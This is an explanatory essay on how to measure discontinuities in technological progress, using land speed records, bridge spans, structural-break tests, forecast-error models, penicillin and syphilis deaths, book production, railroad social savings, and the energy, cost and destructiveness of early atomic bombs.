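A jump can disappear when it is measured against a longer past trend. In land speed records, AI Impacts found that jet cars produced four moderate jumps when past progress was treated as several shorter trends, but none when it was treated as a single long one.

The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends on the past rate used. Just before jet cars took over, the land speed record was rising by only 1.8 miles per hour each year. At that rate, a gain of 36 miles per hour equals 20 years of progress. If the average over a longer history were 6 miles per hour a year, the same gain would equal six years.

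The shorter period seems better for judging whether jet cars departed from recent experience, but it makes the calculation more fragile, because a few slow years can make ordinary progress look like a leap. Even against the trend lines for the shorter period, the first jet car was not a discontinuity. Later jet cars produced the jumps, so the date when a new technology arrives is not a reliable guide to where to split the trend.

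### What a record leaves out

A record series follows the best example in the world, which may be very different from what most people use. The *Great Eastern* was the largest ship for decades, but a series of typical passenger liners would presumably have shown no leap in 1858, because nobody else was building ships like it. Records are the better series for studying what engineers can achieve, while ordinary ships are better for studying what travellers experienced. The choice doesn't always affect the result. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions whether it used only record-setting AI models or all the main releases of three large developers.

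The size of a jump also depends on how "record" is defined. AI Impacts puts the Eiffel Tower of 1889 about 10,000 years ahead of trend among the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead among the tallest structures standing at the time. The all-time record had barely risen since the Egyptian pyramids, so its past rate of growth was close to zero. The series for standing structures has a much steeper recent trend because it includes cathedrals from 1874 and 1876 that were the tallest of their day but did not beat the all-time record.

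Gaps in the data can also make a jump look larger than it was, which may have happened with the early cotton gins. AI Impacts doesn't calculate a jump when there are fewer than two earlier records, or when its researchers expect that missing earlier data would make the result meaningless. It also searches most thoroughly for records from the period just before an apparent jump, because if one is missing, someone else's progress would be attributed to the new development.

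A correctly calculated jump may still not measure how much engineering improved. AI Impacts thought bridge spans were a good measure of technology because extra money can buy more spans more easily than longer ones. But demand clearly affected the George Washington Bridge. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC*, the growth of suburbs and car ownership led to a public outcry for more roads and bridges. Othmar Ammann's 1924 design placed a tower near each shore, so the width of the Hudson largely determined the span. Over a narrower river, the same engineers might have beaten the old record by much less.

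Engineering mattered too. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *George Washington Bridge* credits Ammann's system of stiffening trusses with saving nearly $10 million. The 132-year figure combines engineering progress with the effect of a rich city that needed to cross a wide river. To separate the two, a researcher would need evidence of the longest bridge that engineers could have built in the 1910s if somebody had paid for it.

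### Testing for a break in the trend

Statisticians have more formal ways to decide whether a trend has changed. A structural-break test asks whether two separate lines, one before some date and one after it, fit the data much better than a single line. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge research experiments, uses a simple version called a Chow scan. Its researchers took every date that left at least three data points on each side and fitted separate lines before and after it, on a logarithmic scale. For each date they then calculated a score called the F-statistic:

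F = ((S₁ − S₂) ÷ 2) ÷ (S₂ ÷ (n − 4))

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two lines and n is the number of data points. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have four fitted numbers instead of two, and the 2 and the 4 correct for this. The most likely date for a break is the one with the largest F. Because the scan tries many dates, the largest F must exceed a higher threshold than if the researchers had named one date in advance.

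One of the measures in *TasteVal* doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. The 95 percent range for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months. It narrows to 2.3 to 4.8 months if the date of the break is held fixed, so some of the uncertainty comes from not knowing exactly when the trend changed.

A break test checks for a change in level, pace or both. To express a change in level as years of progress, a researcher can measure the gap at the break between the trend lines fitted before and after it, then divide that gap by the slope of the earlier line. Unlike AI Impacts' method, this uses all the data, so a single odd record at either end has less influence.

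AI Impacts can calculate the size of a jump on the day a new record is set, but a Chow scan like the one in *TasteVal* needs at least two more data points after the record. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) uses a related test, which compares the sum of squared errors without a break to the lowest sum achievable with one. The paper excludes possible break dates close to either end of the series and recommends caution about any break found near those limits.

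A break test can also report a break when growth accelerates smoothly. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that this will happen whenever a trend curves steadily upwards and the test has enough data. The date it gives need not correspond to any event. If Royal Navy tonnage followed something like a hyperbola, a break test would probably still pick out a year, and it would be easy to credit the break to whatever ship the navy launched around then.

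Vera-Valdés recommends testing for a curve directly. One version adds the term t × log(t), which grows slightly faster than time, to the straight line and checks whether the term's coefficient is clearly above zero. A positive result shows that the pace has increased without implying that it changed on a particular date.

### How surprising is the jump?

AI Impacts' calculation gives the size of a jump but not the odds that ordinary noise produced it. Forecast-error models can estimate those odds from how far a measure usually strays from its trend. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) built one using the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer.

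Farmer and Lafond assumed that the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a constant amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks don't fade, so one that lowers the cost this year also lowers every later forecast. The best forecast therefore starts from the latest cost and continues at the average past rate. Calculating that average requires only the first and last costs in the period, because the yearly changes in the logarithm add up to its total change. AI Impacts calculates its past rate the same way, and the model gives some support for this shortcut.

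The uncertainty of a forecast grows with time. Its standard error, or typical size of error, is:

K × √(τ + τ² ÷ m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term under the root comes from new shocks, and the second from not knowing the drift exactly.

This can be combined with AI Impacts' measure. A jump of D years puts the logarithm of the cost D times the drift below its forecast. Dividing by the standard error shows how unusual that is:

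Surprise = D × drift ÷ (K × √(τ + τ² ÷ m))

A forecast based on a reasonably long series misses by more than two standard errors about one time in twenty. The table applies the formula to a jump of ten years, AI Impacts' minimum for a discontinuity, using Farmer and Lafond's rounded estimates for three technologies.

| Technology | Drift per year | Yearly shock | Surprise if the last data point is 1 year old | Surprise if it is 10 years old |
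|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 20.6 | 5.8 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

All six cases count as moderate discontinuities. Even after a ten-year gap in the data, a ten-year jump would be extraordinary for transistors, but it would be quite ordinary for aluminium, whose costs fall so slowly that a few years of random shocks can outweigh a decade of progress. AI Impacts' researchers judge whether a jump is robust in such cases, and the formula replaces part of that judgement with a number.

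Farmer and Lafond tested their model by forecasting costs from various past dates and comparing the forecasts with the known costs. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicted, but the average squared error was about twice what the simple formula gave, probably because the effect of a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. Allowing for this lowers the surprise for solar modules after ten years from 1.8 to about 1.4. Some of the technologies had breaks in their trends, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

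The model works best on annual cost data. Record values are harder to handle because they can't fall and may stand for decades. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, and had trouble finding units that keep the same meaning over time. Televisions, for example, are much better than they once were, so their price alone understates the progress. Bridges and giant ships have only a handful of irregular records spread over centuries, which is seldom enough data to estimate the noise. The best a researcher can do in such cases is to calculate the jump from every trend that fits the past reasonably well and report the whole range.

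## Measuring impact on the world

Impact measures, such as deaths from a disease or national income, track what a technology changed in the world. The size of a jump is calculated the same way as for performance or cost, but it is hard to decide how much of the change to credit to the technology, because many other things also affect deaths and incomes.

Before calculating anything, a researcher needs to settle five points:

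1. **Outcome.** It should matter to people and be narrow enough for the technology to move it. Syphilis, for instance, was never common enough for a cure to have a visible effect on life expectancy, so deaths from syphilis are a better measure of what penicillin did.
2. **Counterfactual.** This is what would have happened without the technology. Without railroads, Americans might have relied on wagons, on the canals they already had or on new canals.
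3. **Time resolution.** Annual figures can show whether a change took one year or ten. Totals for whole centuries can't.
4. **Spread.** Decades may separate the invention of something from the day when most people have it, and the impact depends on both.
5. **Other causes.** Anything else that changed at about the same time could explain part of the result.

### Penicillin and syphilis

Doctors first treated a patient with penicillin in 1941, and American manufacturers were mass-producing it by 1944. It quickly became the preferred treatment for syphilis. US deaths from the disease eventually fell by 98 percent, which makes penicillin a natural candidate for an abrupt impact.

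AI Impacts found no sudden drop in US syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015 worth even ten years of progress on the earlier trend. The largest was worth about five years and came around 1940, too early for penicillin to have caused it. In June 1942 there was still only enough American penicillin to treat ten people, and doctors did not try it on syphilis until 1943.

The cause of the early drop is unclear. The only other candidate AI Impacts identified is a national campaign of public education, blood tests and a network of clinics, launched in 1938 by the US Surgeon General, Thomas Parran. The AI Impacts researchers call the timing strange and think they may have misunderstood something.

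Reported cases followed a similar pattern, falling by around 80 percent over fifteen years. The largest single change, in 1944, equalled four years of progress at the earlier rate. This evidence is weaker, however, because the series begins only in 1941. The earlier trend therefore covers just three years, and penicillin may already have affected the last of them.

Deaths were unlikely to fall abruptly even if treatment improved abruptly, because syphilis kills slowly. Before penicillin, it killed 10 percent of infected people within 40 years, according to Peterman and Kidd's *Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968—2015*. Suppose that the number of infections is steady, that deaths are spread evenly over those 40 years, and that a new drug cures every new infection but no old ones. Annual deaths would then fall by one fortieth of their original level each year, reaching zero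 after 40 years. The real decline could be faster, since penicillin could also help people with older infections, but a smooth fall in deaths is still weak evidence that treatment improved smoothly.

Measures closer to the treatment itself give mixed results. Penicillin does not seem to have cured a larger share of the patients who finished their treatment. Arsenic and bismuth, the usual drugs before it, reportedly cured more than 90 percent of them, while an early figure for penicillin is 85 percent. But the older treatment took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it to be cured. Penicillin took around eight days, and nearly everyone could complete the course. A rough calculation for everyone who began treatment gives:

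Arsenic and bismuth: 25 percent finished × 90 percent cured ≈ 23 percent

Penicillin: nearly 100 percent finished × 85 percent cured ≈ 85 percent

The two cure rates may not use the same definition of success, and the figure for people who gave up treatment is puzzling, since untreated syphilis was dangerous. If that figure is right, penicillin's main gain was that patients could bear the treatment. Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, estimated that on this measure penicillin might be worth at least thirty years of progress. The estimate assumes little had improved since Salvarsan, an arsenic drug that doctors began using in 1910.

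In a later study, AI Impacts tentatively doubted that there was a large discontinuity in the total cost of treatment, including the suffering it caused. Salvarsan had already been an enormous advance on mercury, which patients often took for years and which killed many of them. The two judgements are compatible, since a discontinuity of thirty years would be moderate.

### The printing press

The printing press shows how much the verdict depends on time resolution. Johannes Gutenberg invented his press around 1439. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* measures its effect with estimates for Western Europe by the historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden. Each figure is the number of books produced in the previous hundred years, with one figure per century up to 1500 and one every fifty years after that.

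The usual calculation gives jumps of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550. But it also gives jumps of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, long before Gutenberg, so Grace sees a clearer effect of the printing press in the doubling time, which fell from 104 years to 43.

Century totals can hide a jump or make one appear where there was none. Two hypothetical histories show how. In both, yearly book production doubles every 104 years until 1450. In the first, production doubles overnight in 1450 and then resumes growing at the old rate. In the second, there is no overnight change, but production doubles every 43 years from 1450. The table shows the jumps a researcher would find by comparing century totals with the old growth rate.

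| Change in 1450 | True jump | Jump found in 1500 | Jump found in 1550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production doubles overnight | 104 years | 69 years | 35 years |
| Growth speeds up, without a jump | None | 24 years | 60 years |

The overnight doubling is a large discontinuity, but it appears as two moderate ones in the century totals, because half of the period up to 1500 came before the change. Faster growth alone also appears as two moderate discontinuities, although production never jumped. A researcher with annual figures could easily tell the two histories apart.

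Another weakness of the estimates is that Buringh and van Zanden derived manuscript production from a sample and had to apply many corrections. They found that the number of universities and monasteries and the growth of towns explain almost 60 percent of the variation in medieval book production per person. The old trend is therefore a poor measure of improvements in copying, and it is hard to know how it would have continued without the press.

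Prices are closer to what the press changed, but the data are no better, with only 32 price quotes from before 1450. The real price of books in England dropped sharply after printing arrived, but it had also dropped around 1350, perhaps because paper was replacing parchment. If the past trend starts after the 1350 drop, the press looks like a discontinuity for a wide range of plausible past rates, but if the trend includes that drop, the later one could be a continuation of the trend.

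AI Impacts wanted to measure pages produced per worker per hour, but could not find the data. By one estimate, the labour cost of a book fell by a factor of about 340. If that is roughly right, the cost of making a copy may well have fallen abruptly, while the number of books grew over generations. Cheaper books led readers to buy more and gave other people a reason to learn to read, and the growing market made printing cheaper still.

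### What the railroads were worth

Economic historians have another way to measure impact, which does not require a long trend. They estimate how much more people would have had to pay to do the same things without the new technology. This amount is called the social saving. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives the usual formula:

Social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity bought at the new price

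If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise cost them $10, the social saving is $2 million. Researchers usually express the saving as a share of national income.

The economic historian Robert Fogel introduced the method to test the common belief that railroads had been essential to American growth. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), he pointed out that the railroads' success against the canals was weak evidence for this belief. If the two services were nearly interchangeable, a small difference in price would have been enough for the railroads to take most of the traffic.

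Fogel took the grain and meat shipped from the main Midwestern markets to the East and South in 1890 and estimated what it would have cost to send them without long-distance railroads, mostly by water. Boats would have been $38 million cheaper based on freight rates alone, but he then added costs that the rates left out.

| Extra cost of doing without the railroads | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
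| Freight rates | −38 |
| Lost cargo | 6 |
| Moving goods between vessels | 16 |
| Larger stocks | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from water | 20 |
| Canals and river works paid for by taxes | 18 |
| Total | 70 |

Fogel assumed that merchants could make up for slow boats, and for the five months a year when the water routes were closed, by keeping an extra half-year of shipments in store. He used the cost of these larger stocks to put a price on both problems. The total saving of $70 million was about 0.6 percent of gross national product (GNP), though Fogel described it as about 1 percent. He calculated that losing 1 percent would have set the economy back by roughly three months.

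Fogel's 1964 book extended the estimate to short journeys and other freight. Leunig reports the result as at most 4.7 percent of GNP in 1890, excluding passengers. The result depends heavily on the choice of counterfactual. Fogel argued that without railroads Americans would have found it worthwhile to dig another 5,000 miles of canals, and he used detailed maps to work out where. If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. Even researchers who agree on the method can reach very different estimates. Albert Fishlow's for 1890 was about twice Fogel's.

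Some critics think the method exaggerates the benefits, because it assumes that people would have bought just as much at the old price as they did at the new one. The error grows with the fall in price, so the method is least accurate for the most dramatic inventions. Leunig calculates that if the price falls to a tenth of its old level and people still spend the same total on the product, buying ten times as much, the true gain to consumers is only 26 percent of the social saving. Fogel later accepted the criticism, and allowing for this kind of demand lowers his agricultural estimate by 28 percent. This did little harm to his main argument, which was that even a generous estimate was small.

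Other critics think the method misses important benefits. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport also let other industries grow and produce more cheaply. He suggested the full benefit could be ten times the social saving, although he did not name any industries where this had happened. Leunig suggests the mail-order company Sears as an example, since it offered perhaps 40,000 products in its 1897 catalogue and could not have delivered them as effectively by canal.

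*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) provides better evidence for such wider gains. In the average county, American manufacturers spent only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. This suggests that many produced less than was worthwhile for the country, for example because they could not borrow enough to expand. When railroads gave them access to more customers and suppliers, they expanded, and their revenue grew by more than their costs.

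Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railroads, but with the same population, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower. This is in addition to a loss of 2.7 percent from higher transport costs, a figure they take from Fogel. If the population had been smaller, as seems plausible in a country with so much immigration, the loss could have been as high as 27 percent. They also find that Fogel's extra canals would have prevented only a small part of the loss. A social saving such as Fogel's is therefore not a safe upper limit on the value of a technology.

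These percentages can be converted into years of progress. Fogel's figure of three months for 1 percent implies that the economy was growing by about 4 percent a year. At that rate, his 4.7 percent equals about 15 months of growth, and the 27 percent equals about eight years if a loss of productivity is treated as an equal loss of national income. So even if the whole railroad network had appeared overnight, national income would have jumped by less than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. National income is so broad a measure that even a very valuable technology may not produce a discontinuity in it.

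### Why impact usually lags behind performance

New technologies often perform too poorly at first to have much impact. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) gives several examples. The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin did not make enough of it to save the first patient. The first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication.

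Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors trying to reach a milestone concentrate on the few properties they need and neglect the rest. For example, a team trying to be first across an ocean will give up cargo space for range. Once the invention works, many easy improvements remain, so progress is often fast. The greatest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years before the laser and every six months for more than fifteen years after it.

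The atomic bomb is the clearest exception Korzekwa knows of. Its designers worked in secret, in a hurry and with extremely scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. Korzekwa did not check his patterns rigorously, and most of his cases were already candidates for discontinuities. He estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one of his four patterns was mostly wrong.

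Even a good product takes time to spread. Some cotton planters were still using foot gins sixty years after Whitney's invention. Nick von Tunzelmann, cited by Leunig, estimated that the social saving from steam engines in Britain was only about 0.2 percent of national income in 1800, with James Watt's improvements accounting for about half of that. Leunig expects the figure to be much larger for later dates, when there were more engines and they cost less to run.

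Slow adoption smooths a technology's total impact even if every user sees a sudden change. Suppose output per worker normally grows by 2 percent a year, and a new machine doubles the output of anyone who uses it. Each new user gains 35 years of progress at once. If a twentieth of workers get the machine each year, national output rises by an extra 5 percent in the first year, or about two and a half years of progress. The extra growth is slower in each later year. After twenty years the country has gained the full 35 years of progress, but there was no discontinuity in any single year.

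Some technologies also require people to reorganise their work. Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations were operating in New York and London by the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They reached half about two decades later, and the big rise in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

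At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order that suited the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. But this often required a new factory, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still made money. A performance measure for electric motors would have shown most of the progress decades before it appeared in output per worker.

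### When impact is more abrupt

A small improvement can have a large effect if it takes users across a threshold. At the prices in Fogel's study, wheat was worth $30 a ton in Chicago, and a wagon cost 25 cents per ton for each mile. The cost of transport therefore equalled the entire value of the wheat after 120 miles:

$30 ÷ $0.25 per mile = 120 miles

If wagons became 10 percent cheaper, the limit for selling wheat would move to 133 miles from the market. A farmer 20 miles away would save only 50 cents a ton, while a farmer 130 miles away, who couldn't sell wheat before, would just be able to. Total wheat production would probably still rise gradually, because farms lie at different distances from the market. A threshold makes the total jump only if many users reach it at once.

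Impact can also be abrupt in a contest with one winner. A slight advantage may decide a battle or a race for a patent, and the winner gets everything. The size of the impact is then weak evidence of the size of the technical advance. The result is also hard to measure in years of progress, because winning or losing a war is not a quantity with a steady past rate.

The third route is rapid copying. By June 1942, American manufacturers had made enough penicillin for ten patients. Two years later they had 2.3 million doses ready for the invasion of Normandy, thanks to a better fermentation method and a government plan for mass production. But syphilis deaths did not fall abruptly, because they also depend on how long the disease takes to kill.

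A new way of organising work can also spread quickly, especially within one large company. Between 1909 and 1916, Ford cut the price of its Model T from $960 to $360. Leunig attributes this to the production line and puts the social saving in 1916 at $453 million, or about 1 percent of US national income. That figure is probably too high, since many buyers could not have afforded the old price. If total spending on the cars would have been the same at either price, the gain to consumers was about half as much, which is still a large effect for one company to have in seven years.

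### Trends that were already under way

The most common mistake in measuring impact is to credit a technology with a change that had already begun. Annual figures show that syphilis deaths fell most steeply before penicillin arrived in the early 1940s, but someone who knew only that deaths fell steeply in that decade would naturally credit the drug. US cotton output was also already rising fast before Whitney's gin.

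It is easy to make the same mistake about the American railroads. Fogel notes that between 1841 and 1850, railroad mileage grew by 160 percent and pig iron production by 100 percent. The railroads needed iron, but that does not show that they caused the growth in iron production. Railroad companies also had good reason to build lines in places that were already growing.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg address this problem by looking at railroad lines built far from the counties they study. A new railroad in one state can give a factory in another state access to more customers, and its builders are unlikely to have chosen the route because that distant factory was doing well. After controlling for nearby railroad construction, they still found that productivity grew more in counties whose market access improved more. From 1860 to 1880, a one-standard-deviation larger improvement (a typical difference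 between counties) raised a county's productivity by about 20 percent.

A technology can also have an effect without changing the trend. By 1940, clinics and arsenic drugs may have been close to the limit of what they could achieve. If so, syphilis deaths would have levelled off without penicillin, and the drug saved many lives by keeping an existing decline going. The calculation in years of progress assumes that the old trend would have continued, so it measures how far the result departed from that trend. Estimating how many lives penicillin saved would require separate evidence of what would have happened without it, such as a comparison between places that received the drug at different times.

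## Explosives: energy per kilogram, energy per dollar, destruction and strategic effect

The first atomic bombs were thousands of years ahead of trend on some measures but didn't set a record on others. The United States built them in the Manhattan Project, a crash programme that cost $1.83 billion, and dropped two on Japan in 1945. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August released as much energy as about 13,000 tons of TNT. The plutonium bomb that hit Nagasaki three days later released as much as about 21,000 tons, as Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

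### Energy per kilogram

An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is the number of kilograms of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of that explosive. Gunpowder, the earliest known explosive, has a factor of about 0.5. Over the eleven centuries after its invention, chemists raised the record to a little under 2. The Nagasaki bomb, "Fat Man", had a factor of about 4,500.

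AI Impacts treats the earlier trend as exponential. With rounded values, and with 800 and 1942 as the dates of the first and last chemical records, the calculation is:

Past rate: ln(2 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,142 years ≈ 0.001214 per year

New gain: ln(4,500 ÷ 2) ≈ 7.72

Jump: 7.72 ÷ 0.001214 − 3 years ≈ 6,360 years

If the last chemical record was 1.8 instead of 2, the jump is about 6,970 years, close to AI Impacts' figure of 7,000.

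Changing the trend alters the size of this jump but not the verdict. AI Impacts still gets more than three thousand years if it leaves out gunpowder, and a straight line through the rounded values gives more than three million. The bomb would have been less than a century ahead only if explosives had been improving by nearly 8 percent a year, and they were improving by about 0.12 percent. The comparison also slightly understates the bomb's advantage, because the bomb's mass includes the casing and machinery, while the figures for chemical explosives cover only the explosive.

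The cause lies in physics. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while an atomic bomb splits their nuclei, where much stronger forces are at work. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, compares the energy stored in various materials:

| Material | Source of energy | Megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| TNT | Chemical | 4.6 |
| Petrol | Chemical | 44.4 |
| Compressed hydrogen | Chemical | 142 |
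| Tritium | Nuclear decay | 583,529 |
| Uranium | Nuclear fission | 80,620,000 |

Grace's list has no material between hydrogen and tritium, which differ in energy per kilogram by a factor of about 4,000. An inventor moving from chemical to nuclear energy therefore had no intermediate material to try.

A large gap in potential does not guarantee a large jump in practice, as the modest start of jet cars shows. But Grace argues that the first atomic bomb could not have been weak, because a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass. In a smaller or less dense lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape without splitting another nucleus, and the chain reaction dies out.

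A reader of Grace's post objected that weak nuclear weapons exist. The American Davy Crockett had a yield of only 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from low-grade plutonium may blow itself apart before releasing much energy. This shows that the first nuclear weapons could have released less total energy than they did. The objection is weaker for energy per kilogram, because the Davy Crockett was also very light.

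The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium and, on the figures above, released little more than 1 percent of the energy that complete fission would have produced. Even so, each kilogram of uranium released as much energy as about 200,000 kilograms of TNT.

The need for a critical mass, often treated as the reason the bomb arrived so abruptly, explains very little of the jump, as Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear test. Even if weapons had become stronger gradually over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The critical mass would have mattered more if research had been slow, because it would have kept weak bombs from filling the gap.

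### Energy per dollar

Energy per kilogram matters when someone has to carry the bomb. If the aim is only a big explosion at the lowest price, the relevant measure is energy per dollar, on which AI Impacts finds no clear advance.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, marginal cost | $16,800 |
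| Early atomic bombs, average cost | $111,000 |
| Planned US arsenal, 2013 | $400 |

The marginal cost is the cost of making one more bomb. The average cost also includes the factories and research, spread over the nine bombs that the United States had built by the summer of 1946:

Marginal cost: $335 million ÷ 20,000 tons ≈ $16,800 per ton

Average cost: $20 billion ÷ (9 × 20,000 tons) ≈ $111,000 per ton

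AI Impacts calls its evidence weak, and its marginal cost estimate rests on an anecdote. Before the Nagasaki mission, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb had cost. Sweeney guessed about $25 million, or $335 million in 2014 dollars. Ord's estimate for a uranium bomb is much higher. He divides the $291 million spent on operating the uranium plants up to the end of 1945 by the roughly three bombs' worth of uranium they had produced, which gives $97 million per bomb. For a yield of 13,000 tons, that is about $100,000 per ton in 2014 dollars, nearly as much as AI Impacts' average cost. Both estimates may be right, because the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, which was much cheaper to make.

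The price of TNT has problems of its own. AI Impacts dates it to 1920, but the 44 cents a pound comes from a congressional hearing on a 1918 spending bill. US consumer prices rose by about a third between those years, so converting from 1918 would make TNT cost nearly $14,000 a ton in 2014 dollars, not far below the plutonium bomb. Either way, it is a price from around the First World War, and a price from the 1940s would be a much better comparison. Without one, it is still possible to work out how expensive TNT would need to have been:

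$25 million ÷ (20,000 tons × 2,000 pounds) = 62.5 cents per pound

If TNT cost less than that in 1945, it was cheaper than a plutonium bomb for the same energy.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, compares the $25 million bomb with $21 million for an equivalent amount of TNT. The post gives the bomb's yield as 200 kilotons, which must be a mistake for 20. At 44 cents a pound, 20,000 tons of TNT cost $17.6 million, while 200,000 tons would have cost $176 million. Reusing the 200-kiloton figure would therefore make the bomb appear to cost about a seventh as much as the equivalent TNT.

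These comparisons also favour conventional weapons because they count only the explosive filling and leave out the casing, fuse and assembly. Wartime spending gives a rough estimate of the difference. Ord reports that the United States spent $2.8 billion on bombs, mines and grenades. According to *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, a reprint of the US government's studies of the air war, Allied aircraft dropped about 2.7 million tons of bombs in Europe and 656,400 tons in the Pacific. Dividing the spending by the total tonnage gives about $830 per ton of bombs. A typical 500-pound bomb was half explosive by weight, so a ton of explosive in finished bombs cost about $1,670, compared with $1,250 per ton of TNT equivalent for the plutonium bomb.

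This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The British dropped many of those bombs, which makes the American cost per ton look too low, while the mines, grenades and unused bombs make it look too high. The estimate still suggests that the plutonium bomb roughly matched conventional bombs on cost, and was perhaps slightly cheaper, if development costs are ignored. AI Impacts could not express the result in years of progress because it had no long series of prices for explosives.

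Energy per dollar later improved by nearly 6 percent a year, as the cost of a given amount of energy fell from $16,800 in 1946 to $400 in 2013. The 2013 figure is rough, partly because some of the planned weapons were refurbished old ones. It also understates the energy per dollar that was possible, since by then the United States was not trying to buy as much energy as it could. For example, one new bomb in the plan had a maximum yield of 50 kilotons and replaced one with a maximum yield of 360 kilotons.

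#### Why the costs were so close

Grace considers several explanations for why such a powerful weapon was not a bargain. One is that people start a project as soon as it becomes slightly worthwhile. If costs fall a little each year, a project that is an excellent deal this year would already have been a good deal last year, and somebody would have started it then. On this account, a new technology could be suddenly powerful only if it were also expensive. The timing counts against this explanation for the bomb, even though the bomb seems to match the pattern. Physicists mostly did not consider a bomb plausible until around 1939, so nobody had been waiting for it to become affordable.

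Another explanation is that people had long wanted cheap explosives and had already found many small ways to improve them, which left less room for a sudden gain. Grace thinks the bomb is some evidence for this.

A third possibility is that the United States deliberately gave up the bomb's cost advantage to get it sooner, paying for extra speed until the bomb was only about as cost-effective as older weapons. Ord's history fits this well. Enriching uranium took about 60 percent of the project's budget, and the Americans tried every promising method at once. They gave up on centrifuges, but small teams got them working after the war with fairly minor changes, and they turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks centrifuges could have worked during the war too. A slower project might therefore have produced a large jump in energy per dollar, and the similar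 costs in 1945 may reflect wartime haste more than how technology usually advances.

### Destruction

Generals did not want energy for its own sake. They wanted to destroy targets, and a large bomb is an inefficient way of using energy to do that. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows with the cube root of its energy, so the area grows more slowly than the energy:

Area destroyed ∝ energy^(2/3)

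A bomb with 1,000 times the energy of a smaller one reaches ten times as far and destroys 100 times the area. A thousand of the smaller bombs, with the same total energy as the large one, would destroy ten times as much area as it does if perfectly spaced.

Patrick Blackett, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had advised the Royal Air Force, used this to argue that nuclear weapons were less revolutionary than they seemed. He calculated that a 20-kiloton bomb would do less damage than 2 kilotons of high explosive split among many small bombs. The lecture notes *City Busting, the Nuclear Weapons Revolution, and Precision Guidance* (2022) reply that an air force would need many more bombers to deliver the small bombs, and that these would have to survive the enemy's defences, so the saving on aircraft would more than make up for the energy a nuclear bomb wastes.

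The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which the government set up to study the effects of the air war, made estimates that support both sides. In *How the Atomic Bomb Works*, part of its work on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it calculated that matching the damage and casualties at Hiroshima would have taken 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs. That is about a sixth of the weight of TNT that would have released the same energy, so Blackett was right about the waste. But carrying those bombs would have taken 210 B-29 bombers, the largest the Americans had, with 10 tons each. (The Survey's summary report puts the number at 220.)

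#### Per aircraft and per raid

The Survey also compared the two atomic attacks with the fire raid on Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945, the most destructive conventional attack on a city, and with the average of 93 raids on Japanese cities. The last two rows are calculated from its figures.

| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo | Average raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 1 | 1 | 279 | 173 |
| Tons of ordinary bombs | None | None | 1,667 | 1,129 |
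| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Killed or missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 | 1,850 |
| Square miles destroyed per bomber | 4.7 | 1.8 | 0.057 | 0.010 |
| Deaths per bomber | About 75,000 | About 37,500 | 300 | 11 |

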